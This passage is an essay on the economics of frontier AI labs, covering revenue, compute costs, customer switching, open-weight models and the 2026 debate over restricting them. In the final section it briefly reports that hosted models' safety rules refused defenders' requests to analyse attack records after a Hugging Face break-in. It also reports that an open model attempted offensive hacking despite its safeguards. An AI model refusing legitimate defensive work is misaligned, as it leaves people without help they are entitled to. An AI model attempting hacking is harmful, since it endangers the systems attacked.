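Nicolas accepts that each model becomes a commodity within months but thinks critics draw the wrong conclusion from this, because customers pay for whichever model is ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep releasing the leading models. The two labs together receive 86% of companies' spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier.

Recent slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that customers switch readily when a lab's models disappoint them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a run of models that customers disliked, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed several early testers, one of whom did not recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for programming. If contracts or habit kept customers from switching, a weak model should not have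 hurt either company so quickly. These are only two episodes, though, and other causes could have contributed, such as customers using less AI in the summer, a claim Mowshowitz mentions.

The GPT-6.2 episode also shows that customers pay for things an index score doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis ranked a GPT-6.2 model second overall, and Sol was very good value by its measure, yet revenue didn't grow.

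Anthropic's 85% gross margin leaves out most of what it spends to stay ahead. Over nine months, it had about $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $4.8 billion on serving customers, but its total bill for computing and infrastructure, including the development of new models, was $18.8 billion. If customers leave when a lab stops improving its models, development is as necessary to sales as serving customers is. After the whole computing bill, Anthropic had 43% of its revenue left to cover staff and other costs.

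The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing bill fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. A leading lab can bring in enormous revenue without earning a profit, especially when two or three companies are spending heavily to overtake one another.

### Distribution, trust and capacity

Customers may also stay for reasons that have little to do with the model. Some of the best evidence comes from Mozilla's survey of developers, which is more persuasive because Mozilla campaigns for open software. More developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning use in a working product. Only 17% of the developers complained that open models performed too poorly. More mentioned the cost of infrastructure (27%),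 security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). When a company buys a closed model, the provider handles most of these as part of the service.

Patience stresses distribution, the ability to reach customers and sell to them. Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October, but has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through. Google's Gemini agent chooses between Google's own models and Claude for each job. Patience argues that whoever makes that choice for companies will control the relationship with them. If so, some of the protection that distribution provides belongs to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which already sell cloud services to those companies, and the labs will have to share the revenue.

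Anthropic's contracts give it little protection against a loss of revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue, while Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on computing. It is offering customers discounts to sign longer contracts. Patience is more concerned that two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half.

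Switching is also getting easier. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that programming tools, data platforms and expense software now include a feature that sends each request to a suitable model. Swift argues that the software around the model is even easier to replace than the model, in reply to the claim that the labs' protection now lies in that software. Moonshot advertises K3 as a substitute that works inside the American labs' own programming tools.

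The case for serving capacity as an advantage is better. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, roughly half its computing bill, although short-term computing cost much more than long-term supply. It would hardly have paid that much without customers waiting. A rival with an equally good model but no chips could not have served them. This advantage will last only while computing is scarce, and the long contracts that secure capacity would become a burden if demand fell.

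For now, investors expect the labs to do well, though they may be wrong. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offering price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Why companies give models away

Training a frontier-class model is expensive, so a company that gives one away presumably expects to gain elsewhere. NVIDIA benefits from free models because companies need chips to run them. Economists call products that are used together complements, and when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Axios reports that NVIDIA is betting on this effect with its Nemotron models. NVIDIA also bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September.

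Amazon has a similar reason, since it rents out the computers on which customers would run Ergo. A free model also gives Amazon something to offer besides Claude, whose revenue it has to share with Anthropic. Amazon has pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models.

Meta's reasoning is less clear. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, it gave away Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model, and that the free one will be good enough for many of the buyers Muse Wonder needs. But Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by making models cheap, and it has an interest in preventing OpenAI or Google from controlling a technology it depends on.

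Giving models away can also hurt a competitor. Swift thinks this partly explains Chinese policy, since free models lower the value of what American labs sell. He also takes seriously President Xi Jinping's description of open AI as a public good, and points out that both motives lead to the same policy. Chinese developers also have a practical reason to release their models, because foreign companies that would never send data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

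### Restricting open weights

Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Krikorian's introduction to the Mozilla report. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions", but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The companies' positions mostly matched their commercial interests, although Google also gives away its Gemma models.

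The case for restrictions is mainly about safety. Swift describes a joint British and American assessment, which found that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting it. Nobody can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. But a break-in at Hugging Face in July showed a drawback of depending on closed models. When the defenders asked hosted models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safety rules blocked the requests, and the defenders finished the analysis with a Chinese open model on their own computers.

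The commercial effect of a restriction would depend on which models it covered. A ban on Chinese models alone would leave Americans with Ergo, Nemotron and Inkling. Village estimates that the best new American open models typically arrive three months after a Chinese model of the same level, so these customers would fall a few months further behind.

A ban on all open weights would remove the alternative that Patience says limits the labs' prices. By Village's October figures, few customers would notice immediately, because closed models were already the best buy at 97% of budgets. In June, open models were the best buy at 41% of budgets. The larger effect would come later, if closed labs no longer had to respond to each cheap DeepSeek release with something cheaper. Companies in other countries could keep using the free models, so American companies might pay more for AI than their foreign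 competitors.
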